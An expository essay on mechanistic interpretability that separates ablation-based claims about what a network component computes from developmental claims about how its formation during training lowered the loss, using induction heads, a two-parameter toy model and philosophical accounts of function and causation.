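# Developmental Causal Claims and Ablation Claims about Trained Neural Networks

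## Training runs, checkpoints and the induction head

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts as well as its behaviour. They may claim that a part carries out some computation in the finished network, or that the part's formation during training made the network better at something. These two kinds of claim are easy to confuse, and the standard example is the induction head, a small piece of a language model that continues patterns from earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these heads form early in training, at the same time as a sudden improvement in the models' use of context. They proposed that the heads might account for most of that ability.

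### Loss, weights and checkpoints

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that followed. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and it is about 0.69 nats when $p$ is 0.5 and about 3.0 nats when $p$ is 0.05. The training loss is the average over many tokens, so the same small fall can come from a slight improvement on all tokens or a large improvement on one kind. A loss drop is a fall in the training loss, overall or on one kind of token, within a stated interval of training.

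Training works by changing the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that fix how it transforms an input. At each step of gradient descent the training program computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased, and then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$W \leftarrow W - \lambda \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

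Here $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) takes $L$ to be the expected loss over all possible data, as theoretical work often does. A real run estimates it from a fresh batch of text at each step. The small models in the 2022 study trained on about 10 billion tokens in 10,000 steps, or roughly a million tokens a step. The update rule moves each weight according to its own local effect on the loss, without reference to parts or capabilities. Because all the weights move at once, it is hard to say afterwards which change was responsible for an improvement.

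Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. They vary with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. An experimenter can therefore either overwrite an activation while leaving the weights unchanged, or alter the training run so that it produces different weights.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training (Olsson and colleagues call it a snapshot). Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can run any test on it that they can run on the finished network. A series of checkpoints shows roughly when a part of the network appeared, and more frequent checkpoints make the estimate more precise.

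### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the dominant design for language models. It represents each token of the text as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

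where $h'_\ell$ stands for the sum of the first two terms. The running total $h$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

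The residual stream is a sum in which the output of each part of the network is a separate term, so a researcher can delete or replace that term and see what happens. The separation is not quite exact, because transformers also rescale the stream at each layer. A component is any part of a network that a researcher can single out and intervene on in this way, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, or a circuit made of several heads.

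Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at the current and all earlier positions, and softmax turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one earlier position in effect copies information from that position to the current one. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head attends to, which depends on the queries and keys, is separable from what information it moves, which depends on the values and the output matrix.

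An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Much of the early work on induction heads used attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers and are far easier to analyse. They are also less realistic, because MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues.

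### The induction head, step by step

If token A is followed by B in a text and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a two-layer attention-only model, where it requires two heads in different layers.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At the position of B it picks up A and writes it into the residual stream there. The stream at that position now records both that the token is B and that the token before it was A.

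2. In the second layer, at the second A, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B's position encodes A. Query and key match, and the head attends to B.

3. The value at that position carries the identity of B. The head copies it to the current position, and the logit for B goes up.

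The induction head needs the shifted key because a head that compared tokens directly would match the second A with the first A and attend one position too early. Two layers are necessary because, as Muşat and colleagues point out, B and the second A initially share no information. Before any head can match on the fact that A came before B, that information has to reach B's position, and in a standard transformer only an earlier layer can put it there. When the text contained no earlier A, the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attended to a special token at the start and contributed nothing.

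Strictly, "induction head" refers to the second head, and the two heads together form an induction circuit. Muşat and colleagues, however, use "induction head" for the pair.

The rule works whatever A and B are, even on strings of random tokens that no training text would contain. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head as one that shows two behaviors on a repeated random sequence: prefix matching (it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence) and copying (its output raises the logit of the token it attends to). To score prefix matching, they generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times and measure the average share of attention that goes to the expected token. The scores form a continuum, with a clear group of heads well above chance.

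This definition is based on behaviour on an artificial test, so it leaves open what else a head does on real text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that meets the definition and also, when a sentence is given in several languages, attends to the word whose translation comes next. Such cases suggest that induction heads might do more than repeat literal strings. The simple rule also does not fully describe the heads it fits best. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported the results of replacing the attention patterns in two-layer attention-only models with idealised ones. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the first head produced. For the induction head, attention to exact matches of A recovered about 65%, and adding matches on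 two tokens in a row (A B C … A B, predict C) recovered another 10%.

### Two measures called in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use what is in its context without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways, which can give different results.

In the 2022 study, Olsson and colleagues define their in-context learning score as a model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th. Text becomes easier to predict as more of it accumulates, so the loss is on average lower at token 500 and the score is negative. They report amounts of in-context learning with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50, on a geometric average. Barez and colleagues note that taking a difference removes much of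 the effect of the model's general competence. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but Olsson and colleagues found the same pattern with other choices.

Late in training, the score is roughly 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens, and the subtraction cancels that lead. The score therefore barely reflects what large models do with the opening of a text.

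The other measure of in-context learning is accuracy on few-shot tasks, the sense of the term that the GPT-3 paper made familiar in 2020. The prompt contains several solved examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by an unsolved one, and the researcher counts how often the model completes it correctly. Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss difference because it does not depend on a choice of tasks. They conceded that it does not isolate specific behaviours, and said only that general loss correlates with few-shot performance on average. A component could therefore matter for one measure and not the other. For example, a head that repeats characters' names in a novel could lower the loss at token 500 considerably without helping with arithmetic.

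### What the 2022 study did and saw

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. One series had small attention-only models of one to six layers, a second had small models of the same depths with MLP layers, and a third, "full-scale" series ran from 13 million parameters (four layers) to 13 billion (forty layers). A fourth had an altered architecture meant to make induction heads easier to form. Each small model had 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps, and each full-scale model had 14 or 15, at intervals that doubled each time. At every checkpoint, the researchers measured the loss on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and scored attention heads for prefix matching and copying.

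In models with more than one layer, in-context learning develops abruptly, in a window that the study places at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between token 50 and token 500 is under 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it, where it stays for the rest of the run. Induction heads form in the same window, when their prefix-matching scores climb steeply from near zero. The training loss also falls visibly faster during the window than just before or after, producing a bump that is the only departure from the curve's steadily flattening shape. Training loss averages over so many tokens that it hides most changes in a model, so this change must be large or widespread. One-layer models form no induction heads, never gain much in-context learning and have no bump.

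Changes in individual predictions are also consistent with this explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better during the window at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" once the phrase had occurred. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". An induction head would make this mistake, although Olsson and colleagues offer the passage as an illustration, not as systematic evidence.

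The timing of the coincidence is better resolved in the small models than in the full-scale ones. The small models have checkpoints about every 50 million tokens, so the order of events is fairly clear. The full-scale models have one checkpoint at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so at most one falls inside the window. The paper's technical details place the transition in the small models at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, a loose range that overlaps with the first 1.5 billion tokens, when the learning rate was gradually raised. The 34 runs are also not fully independent observations, because all models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. However, a second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same transition.

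Muşat and colleagues found a similar coincidence in timing in a much simpler setting. They trained a simplified two-layer transformer to read a list of item-label pairs and give the label of one item when it appeared again. The loss fell as three parameters grew, and together those parameters make up an induction head. But the task requires little besides induction, so the link between head and loss is close to what one would expect. A model trained on ordinary text learns many things at once, and some other change during the same period could cause both the heads and the better predictions.

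Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the timing alone was not conclusive. They listed possible confounds, removed heads from the small models to see what was lost, and used the altered architecture to shift when the heads could form. They also considered the evidence for induction heads stronger at the transition than at the end of training, since much could change inside a model while its score stayed at 0.4. The co-occurrence result leaves open whether the formation of the heads caused the loss to drop, and whether the heads are responsible for in-context learning in the finished model, many billions of tokens later.

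## The two claims and how they can come apart

Both questions about induction heads are about how a network with the heads differs from one without them. A researcher can get a network without them by disabling the heads in a finished model, or by training a new model in which they never form. The two methods produce different networks, because in the new model all the other weights can adjust throughout training to compensate for the missing heads.

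### Two comparisons

An implementation claim is the claim that a component carries out the computation behind a capability in the finished model. The usual test is ablation: the researcher replaces the component's output with something uninformative, such as zero, and measures how much worse the model does. If $W_t$ stands for the weights at training step $t$ and $\tilde{c}$ for the replacement output, the ablation effect of a component $C$ is

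$$A_C(t) = L(W_t;\ C \leftarrow \tilde{c}) - L(W_t)$$

The weights stay fixed, and only the activations that depend on $C$ change. An ablation at the last step of training is an end-of-training ablation, and one at an earlier checkpoint is a checkpoint ablation. Barez and colleagues define the same quantity for any measure of performance, averaged over a set of prompts, so its value also depends on the prompts and the replacement. They add that an explanation validated at one checkpoint of a model may not hold at another, which is why $A_C$ needs a time index.

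A developmental claim is the claim that the formation of a component during training caused a loss drop or the acquisition of a capability. Here the comparison is between two training runs. Let $W_t^{-C}$ be the weights at step $t$ of a run altered so that $C$ cannot form, while all other weights are free to adapt. The developmental dependence of the loss on $C$ is

$$D_C(t) = L(W_t^{-C}) - L(W_t)$$

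For a loss drop between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$, the relevant number is $D_C(t_2) - D_C(t_1)$, which equals the drop in the normal run minus the drop in the altered run. This number is zero if the loss falls by the same amount in both runs, even if the altered run has the higher loss throughout.

The ablation effect can be much larger than the developmental dependence. The rest of an ablated network developed with $C$ present, whereas in the altered run another component may form that does the same job. The developmental dependence can also be larger than the ablation effect. If $C$ helped something else to develop and then became redundant, ablating it at the end of training does not raise the loss, but a run without it might never have reached the same loss.

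*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, asks researchers, before they interpret a result, to state the exact quantity that would answer their question (the estimand) and the class of interventions that could measure it. The intervention is on an activation for an implementation claim and on the training run for a developmental claim. Joshi and colleagues also caution that, even within a finished model, an ablation shows only the effect of one chosen replacement on the prompts tested. It does not show whether the ablated circuit is the only place where the behaviour could be disrupted.

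A developmental claim can also concern either one run or a way of training. $D_C$ varies from run to run because the initial weights and the order of the data involve chance. A researcher might want its average over many runs, or its value for the run that produced a particular model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to study how models develop, describe the same ambiguity in data attribution, where the aim is to find the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate an example's influence if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, while others estimate its influence in one actual run. These estimates differ because data that comes later in training has more influence, and Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often conflates the two.

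### Necessity, sufficiency and computation

When researchers say that a component implements a capability, they may mean that the capability depends on it, that the component is enough by itself to produce the capability, or that it performs a particular computation. Barez and colleagues call a circuit causally necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and causally sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when researchers replace the signals on every connection outside it with signals from a corrupted input. They report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

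A component is necessary in this sense if removing it, with the other weights unchanged, makes the finished model do worse. This does not imply that every network with the capability needs such a component, or that training could not have produced the capability without it.

A component can also be necessary without computing anything of interest. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream for every text. Later layers were trained with that vector present, so setting it to zero could seriously damage the model's performance, even though the head contributes no information about the text. The previous-token head is a less extreme case, since the induction head depends on it but does the matching and copying itself.

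To support a claim about computation, the researcher has to state a hypothesis about what the component's activations represent and test it. Barez and colleagues describe two such tests. In an interchange intervention, the researcher inserts activations from one input while the model processes another, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In causal scrubbing, the researcher replaces activations with those from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks that the behaviour stays the same. Both tests are more demanding than ablation because the researcher has to predict what the output will be as well as whether it gets worse.

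### Four readings of the developmental claim

The sentence "the formation of the induction heads caused the loss to drop" also has several readings:

1. The heads' own weights moved in a direction that lowered the loss.
2. Without the heads, the drop would not have come.
3. The heads enabled another component to form, and changes in that component lowered the loss.
4. The heads made the drop come earlier than it otherwise would have.

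Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, a paper on Loss Change Allocation, developed a way to measure what a component's own weights contributed. At each step they multiply the distance that each weight moved by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adding these products over all the weights in $C$ and over all steps, with the sign reversed so that a fall in loss counts as positive, gives the allocated loss change:

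$$G_C = -\sum_t \sum_{i \in C} \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i}\bigg|_{W_t} \left(W_{t+1,i} - W_{t,i}\right)$$

For very small steps, this is an integral along the path the weights took, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus the allocations of all the components add up to the total fall in loss. An allocation is negative if a component's weights moved, on balance, in a direction that raised the loss. A weight has an allocation of zero if it stays still or moves only where the slope is zero. A researcher studying one particular loss drop would need to sum over a chosen interval, as *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) does when it applies the method to translation models.

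The formula is a poor approximation for steps of realistic size, because the slope changes during the step. Lan and colleagues found that it overestimated the total fall in loss by 75% to more than 4,000%, depending on the network and the optimiser. They reduced the error to below 0.3% by also computing the slope at intermediate points. But the slopes have to be computed over the entire training set at every step, and the computation this takes was one reason they tested only small image classifiers.

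Allocation does not predict what would happen in a different training run. In a 20-layer image classifier, Lan and colleagues found that the first and last layers had negative allocations on average over ten runs, which means their weights had moved in directions that raised the loss. When the researchers froze the first layer at its random starting values, the other layers contributed less than before and the result was no better. When they froze the last layer, the other layers again contributed less, but the training loss improved. Freezing a layer is a milder change than preventing a component from existing, since a frozen layer still transforms its input. Even so, the other weights adjusted enough to cancel the gain that the negative allocation would suggest for freezing the first layer, and part of the gain for freezing the last.

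Allocation misses the enabling role most easily. Suppose that a model's output is the product $a \cdot b$, that the target is 1, and that the loss is half the squared error. Both numbers start at zero, and $a$ rises to 1 first because it is useful for some other task. The output stays at zero while $b$ is zero, so the loss stays at 0.5 as $a$ rises, and $a$ gets no allocation. Then $b$ rises to 1, the loss falls to zero, and $b$ gets the full 0.5. But if $a$ had stayed at zero, the slope of the loss with respect to $b$ would also have been zero, and $b$ would never have moved. The previous-token head could enable the induction head in the same way, because the induction head's matching step is useless until the previous-token head has written something to match.

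To tell whether the drop is delayed or absent, a researcher has to continue the altered run for long enough. If the run stops at the end of the original window, the researcher can conclude only that the drop had not happened by then.

### A model with two parameters

A very small model is enough to make these quantities disagree. Let the output be $y = u_1 + u_2$, the target 1, and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-y)^2$. Treat $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the two components. Both start at zero, and $u_1$ has a learning rate of 4 against a rate of 1 for $u_2$. For very small steps, gradient descent follows the equations

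$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = 4(1-y), \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} = 1-y$$

The error $1-y$ therefore shrinks as $e^{-5t}$, and the loss falls from 0.5 to zero. Since $u_1$ always grows four times as fast as $u_2$, training ends at $u_1 = 0.8$ and $u_2 = 0.2$.

The allocated loss change of $u_1$ is the slope times the movement, added up over training:

$$G_{u_1} = \int_0^\infty (1-y)\cdot 4(1-y)\,dt = 4\int_0^\infty e^{-10t}\,dt = 0.40$$

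The remaining 0.10 belongs to $u_2$. Ablating $u_1$ at the end leaves $y = 0.2$, so its ablation effect is the resulting loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)^2 = 0.32$. The same calculation for $u_2$ gives 0.02. The two ablation effects add up to 0.34, less than the 0.50 by which the loss fell, because the damage from removing one component depends on whether the other is still there.

If $u_1$ is missing from the start, $u_2$ rises to 1 by itself and the loss still reaches zero, but the error shrinks as $e^{-t}$, five times more slowly. The developmental dependence on $u_1$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2t} - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-10t}$, which peaks at 0.27 near $t = 0.2$, falls to 0.07 by $t = 1$, and then decays to zero. The formation of $u_1$ thus produced 80% of the drop in loss, by allocation, and made the drop happen sooner, but the drop would have happened without it.

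Now add a weak decay to $u_1$ alone, so that it loses 5% of its value per unit of time:

$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = 4(1-y) - 0.05\,u_1$$

At first this makes almost no difference. The loss collapses as before, and $u_1$ climbs to about 0.78. After that, the decay keeps pulling $u_1$ down, which creates a tiny error, and both parameters rise slightly to correct it. The decay then cancels the gain in $u_1$ but not the gain in $u_2$. Over several hundred units of time, $u_1$ falls to zero and $u_2$ rises to 1, while the loss stays below 0.0001. This slow exchange reduces the allocation of $u_1$ by only about 0.003.

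| | $u_1$, no decay | $u_2$, no decay | $u_1$, with decay | $u_2$, with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final value | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Allocated loss change | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ablation effect at the end | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Extra final loss if trained without it | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 0.0001 |

With decay, a researcher who ablated the finished model would find that it depends entirely on $u_2$, although changes in $u_1$ caused most of the fall in loss. Retraining would give another result, since the model can learn the task with either parameter alone.

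In this model, the shares of the drop follow the learning rates, 4 to 1. Lan and colleagues saw something similar in their image classifier. They suspected that the last layer lagged because their optimiser used slopes that were on average nine steps old. When they used more recent slopes for that layer than for the rest, its allocation turned positive, and the allocations of neighbouring layers shrank and eventually turned negative. A component's share of a drop therefore depends partly on how quickly the other components learn.

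The two-parameter model has no inputs and is far simpler than any real network. It is enough to prove that the quantities can disagree, but it gives no evidence of how often they do in language models.

### The identical-weights argument

The disagreement between ablation and history is not a weakness of ablation in particular. An argument from identical weights applies to every test on a finished model:

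1. Once the researcher has chosen the inputs and the intervention, the result of any test on a finished model depends only on its weights.
2. The same weights can have different histories.
3. A developmental claim can be true of one of these histories and false of another.

It follows that no test on the finished model, and no collection of such tests, entails a developmental claim.

The first premise holds because a network's output is a function of its weights and its input. When a researcher overwrites an activation with zero or with a value from another text, the replacement also comes from the weights, the inputs and the researcher's choice. The same is true of path patching, in which the researcher replaces the signal along one chosen route between components.

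The simplest example for the second premise is a copied file. Someone can load the weights of a trained model into a new network, which then has working induction heads although its loss never dropped in any training run. Even if a copy inherits the history of the original, two training runs can reach the same weights by different routes. In the two-parameter model without decay, a training program could freeze one parameter while the other moves. If $u_1$ goes to 0.8 first and $u_2$ follows, the allocated loss change of $u_1$ is 0.48. If they move together it is 0.40, and if $u_1$ moves last it is 0.32. The finished models are identical, and ablating $u_1$ changes the loss by 0.32 in each.

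This also gives us the third premise, at least for claims about how much of a drop came from changes in the component itself. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses an "equivalence class" if researchers cannot distinguish them using the available interactions with a model. For a researcher who has only the finished model, all the training histories that end at its weights form such a class.

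A full set of checkpoints narrows the class but may not settle every reading. Suppose the training program caps $u_2$ at 0.2. In the normal run without decay, $u_2$ only approaches 0.2, so the cap changes none of the checkpoints. But a run without $u_1$ now ends with a loss of 0.32 instead of zero. Two training procedures can therefore produce the same weights at every step and still differ in whether the drop depended on $u_1$. The allocated loss change depends only on the path the weights took, whereas developmental dependence also involves what the procedure would have done on a different path.

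One objection is that researchers usually know roughly how a model was trained, which rules out most of the histories that are possible in principle. An induction circuit needs coordinated weights in two layers, which random initialization would almost never produce, so if a trained model has one, it very probably formed during training. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a component that stays large under such a procedure has probably been useful recently.

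These inferences are reasonable, and they make an ablation result evidence about development. They support the claim that the component formed during training, and they make it more likely that it lowered the loss at some point. They provide much weaker evidence about which drop it caused, or whether a substitute would have formed without it. They also rest on assumptions about training that can be wrong in a given case. In the model with decay, someone who assumed that the most useful component at the end had produced the drop would wrongly choose $u_2$. If the researcher knows the training procedure completely, including the starting weights and the order of the data, the history is fully determined. But they would have to run the training again to learn that history, and tests on the finished model would add no information about it.

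The inference also fails in the other direction, because a component can matter during training and do nothing at the end, like $u_1$ with decay. Biderman and colleagues give a possible case from image classifiers. Selective neurons respond mainly to images of one class, and researchers once hoped to interpret networks through them. Later work found that these neurons damaged the networks' performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) explained them as a vestige of early training. It is unclear whether the neurons lowered the loss when they first formed, but their presence in the finished network was a poor guide to what it relied on.

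### Precedents in philosophy

Philosophers of biology debated a similar pair of ideas in the 1970s, when they tried to define what it means for an organ to have a function. Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973) proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it is the reason animals have hearts. The heart also makes a noise, but that is not why animals have hearts. On this account, an organ's function depends partly on its history. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits the article with reorienting the debate and reads much of the later literature as a refinement of it.

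Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the idea that we assign a function to something in order to explain why it is there, and named Wright's article among those that assumed it. For Cummins, a part's function is whatever capacity of that part helps to explain a capacity of the system that contains it. An assembly line can build a product because each station can do a simpler task and the tasks happen in the right order, and a station's function is the task that appears in this explanation. A part's function does not depend on its history. In one of his examples, a stone falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic of the zodiac, and local people tell the time by its shadow for centuries. Showing the time is the stone's function, although nobody put it there for that purpose.

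An implementation claim is close to a claim about function in Cummins's sense. On his account, a part can have a function without being necessary. The left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, but removing it would do little harm because the right kidney is normally enough. Similarly, ablating a head that carries out a computation might have little effect because another head does the same thing. Cummins also held that such an explanation is more interesting when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, so that the way the parts are organised explains most of the system's capacity. The two-head account of induction does well by this standard, but "this head improves the model's predictions" does badly because it only gives the head a share of the capacity that needed explaining.

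The parallel between Wright's account and developmental claims is less exact. Wright explains why a part is present by citing its effect, whereas a developmental claim explains an effect, the drop in loss, by saying that a part formed. Someone could accept that the induction heads caused the loss to drop and still ask why the heads formed.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room gets colder and a thermostat turns on the furnace, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever connected the thermostat to the furnace, such as an electrician's work, and it explains why a fall in temperature turns on the furnace. In a language model, the second A in a text triggers the prediction of B, and the training run is the structuring cause. An implementation claim describes the model's current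 connection between trigger and prediction, but explaining how that connection came about requires the history of its training.

According to James Woodward's interventionist theory (*Making Things Happen*, 2003), X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X that affects Y only through X would change Y. Both claims about networks meet this standard, but the cause is an activation in the ablation claim and the formation of a component in the developmental claim. Woodward also distinguishes the total effect of a change from the effect that remains when other variables are held fixed. Developmental dependence is a total effect because it includes how the other weights change in response. Ablation at the end of training holds those weights at their final values, so it leaves out any effect the component had on them during training.

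A component can cause a loss drop that would have happened without it, as cases of pre-emption show. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Definitions of actual causation such as that of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005) count her throw as a cause by holding some facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw.

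The two-parameter model without decay has only loosely the same structure, because $u_2$ was already contributing to the drop. Removing $u_1$ from the start makes no difference to the final loss, because $u_2$ then produces the whole drop. But if $u_2$ is held to the path it took in the original run, where it reached 0.2, removing $u_1$ leaves the loss 0.32 higher. A researcher who retrains without a component and sees the same drop has shown that training did not need the component, but the component may still have caused the drop in the original run.

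### Gradient descent and natural selection

Biologists can say that a part is there because of what it does without supposing a designer, since natural selection connects a trait's effects with its survival. Gradient descent provides a similar connection, because the local effects of weight changes help explain the structures that build up. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) borrows further ideas from evolution. A structure in a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or it may have depended on an earlier structure, as a complex eye depends on light-sensitive cells. It may also be a side effect that never did anything useful.

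Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution, and the differences matter for both claims. Selection acts on a population, where organisms with a trait can leave more offspring than those without it. Ordinary training updates a single set of weights using only the local slope of the loss, and never compares a network that has an induction head with one that lacks it. The update uses neither a component's ablation effect nor its developmental dependence, so a component can have a large ablation effect that played no part in its formation.

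A weight's movement during training is also weaker evidence of its usefulness than the analogy suggests. In the networks that Lan and colleagues examined, only 50–58% of the weights that affected the loss at a typical step moved in a direction that lowered it. Most individual weights alternated between lowering the loss and raising it. Noise in the small batches of data, steps too large for a curved loss surface, and momentum, which keeps a weight moving in the direction of earlier steps, all contribute to this. The claim that a component is there because it lowers the loss therefore needs its own evidence, even when the researcher knows that gradient descent produced the component.

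### The distinction in current research

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues apply the distinction to induction heads. They write that ablating an induction head in the final model shows only that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint, and does not support the stronger claim that the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop. For evidence on that claim, they cite the altered architecture that Olsson and colleagues used. They also describe most interpretability research as treating the trained model as static.

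Biderman and colleagues argue more broadly that a science of AI has to explain how models come to behave as they do. They distinguish why a model produced a certain output on a certain input from why it developed that behaviour, and regard a model as a snapshot of a process. In their view, most mechanistic interpretability is still descriptive because it identifies the computations a model performs without explaining their origin. They also see practical value in studying development, because someone who understands how a behaviour develops could intervene before training ends.

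The question of why a behaviour developed is wider than a developmental claim as defined here. An answer might cite the training data or the choice of optimiser without mentioning any component. An experiment might also show that a loss drop occurred because induction heads formed, without showing what caused the heads to form. A full explanation would need to cover both what caused the heads to form and what their formation caused, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

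Biderman and colleagues also accept weaker evidence than the definition of developmental dependence requires. They count research on induction heads as a success for the study of training, and argue that researchers can be confident in a link between a mechanism and a behaviour when the association holds throughout training and in different settings. Repetition makes coincidence unlikely, but it does much less to rule out a common cause, a third change in the network that produces both the component and the loss drop, because such a change could recur in every run. Saphra, a co-author, had taken a stricter position in The Gradient, arguing that causal claims need interventions and that even claims based on watching a model train may need an experiment to confirm them.

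## What ablating a component of the finished network shows

A researcher who ablates a component must choose what replaces its output and how much the rest of the network may change in response. Both choices affect the result, so "ablating induction heads" may mean different operations in different papers.

### Kinds of ablation

In zero ablation, the researcher replaces the component's output with a vector of zeros. This removes everything the component adds to the residual stream, including any part that is the same for every text. The result shows how well the model performs when the component adds nothing.

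Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a large sample of text. This preserves whatever the component adds regardless of the input, so the result shows whether the model needs the output to vary with the text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) ablates the heads of several language models this way.

In resampled ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on another text. The network does produce such activations, which may not be true of an average, but they carry information about the wrong text. The result shows whether it matters that the output came from the original text rather than another. It also depends on which other text the researcher picked. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect of ablation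 varied substantially between them.

All three methods let every later activation change in response. Pattern-preserving ablation instead holds the attention patterns fixed. Olsson and colleagues first run the intact model and save all its attention patterns. They then run it again with one head's output set to zero, and force every head to use the saved patterns. Later heads attend to the same positions as before, and only the information they move can change. The result shows what the head contributes to that information and to the prediction itself, but not its effect on where other heads attend. A researcher could preserve the patterns with any of the three replacements.

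### One head, five results

Take a previous-token head in a simplified two-layer model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, 900 of which never occur in the kind of text at hand. The text contained A followed by B, and A has just appeared again. At every position, the previous-token head writes the identity of the preceding token. It also writes a fixed vector that lowers the logits of the 900 unused tokens by 5. The induction head uses the identities to find B, and raises B's logit by 5. All other logits are zero. The probability of B is then

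$$p(B) = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + 99 + 900\,e^{-5}} \approx 0.59$$

and the loss is 0.54 nats. Ablating the previous-token head gives a different answer each time:

| Ablation | What the model loses | Loss on B | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | the match and the fixed vector | 6.91 | 6.37 |
| Mean | the match | 4.66 | 4.13 |
| Resampled, from a misleading text | the match, with a false one in its place | 5.54 | 5.00 |
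| Zero, patterns preserved | the fixed vector | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| Mean, patterns preserved | nothing | 0.54 | 0 |

In the resampled case, the other text happens to have A just before the position where this text has a token C. The induction head therefore finds a false match and promotes C. With a text that didn't produce a false match, the result would be the same as for mean ablation.

The last row is zero because this head contributes to induction only by directing another head's attention, and the saved patterns already include that contribution. One researcher could report that the head is essential and another that it is irrelevant, and both would have measured correctly. The main ablation results in the 2022 study all preserve the patterns, so the method attributes the effect to the head that fetches B and little or none of it to the head that directed its attention. A small effect for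 a previous-token head in those results would not mean that induction could work without it.

### From damage to implementation

Suppose that ablating a component does make the model worse at some capability. To conclude that the component implements the capability, a researcher needs several further premises:

- The damage comes from losing what the component contributed, and not from abnormal activations that the ablation caused elsewhere.
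- The component contributed to this capability in particular, and not to everything the model does.
- The component carried out the computation itself, and did not merely supply an input to it.
- The score measures the capability.

Olsson and colleagues give an example of how the premise about abnormal activations can fail. A neuron in an MLP layer responds when its total input is high enough. If a head always adds to that input, removing the head can push the neuron below its threshold on every text, even though the head played no meaningful role in what the neuron detects.

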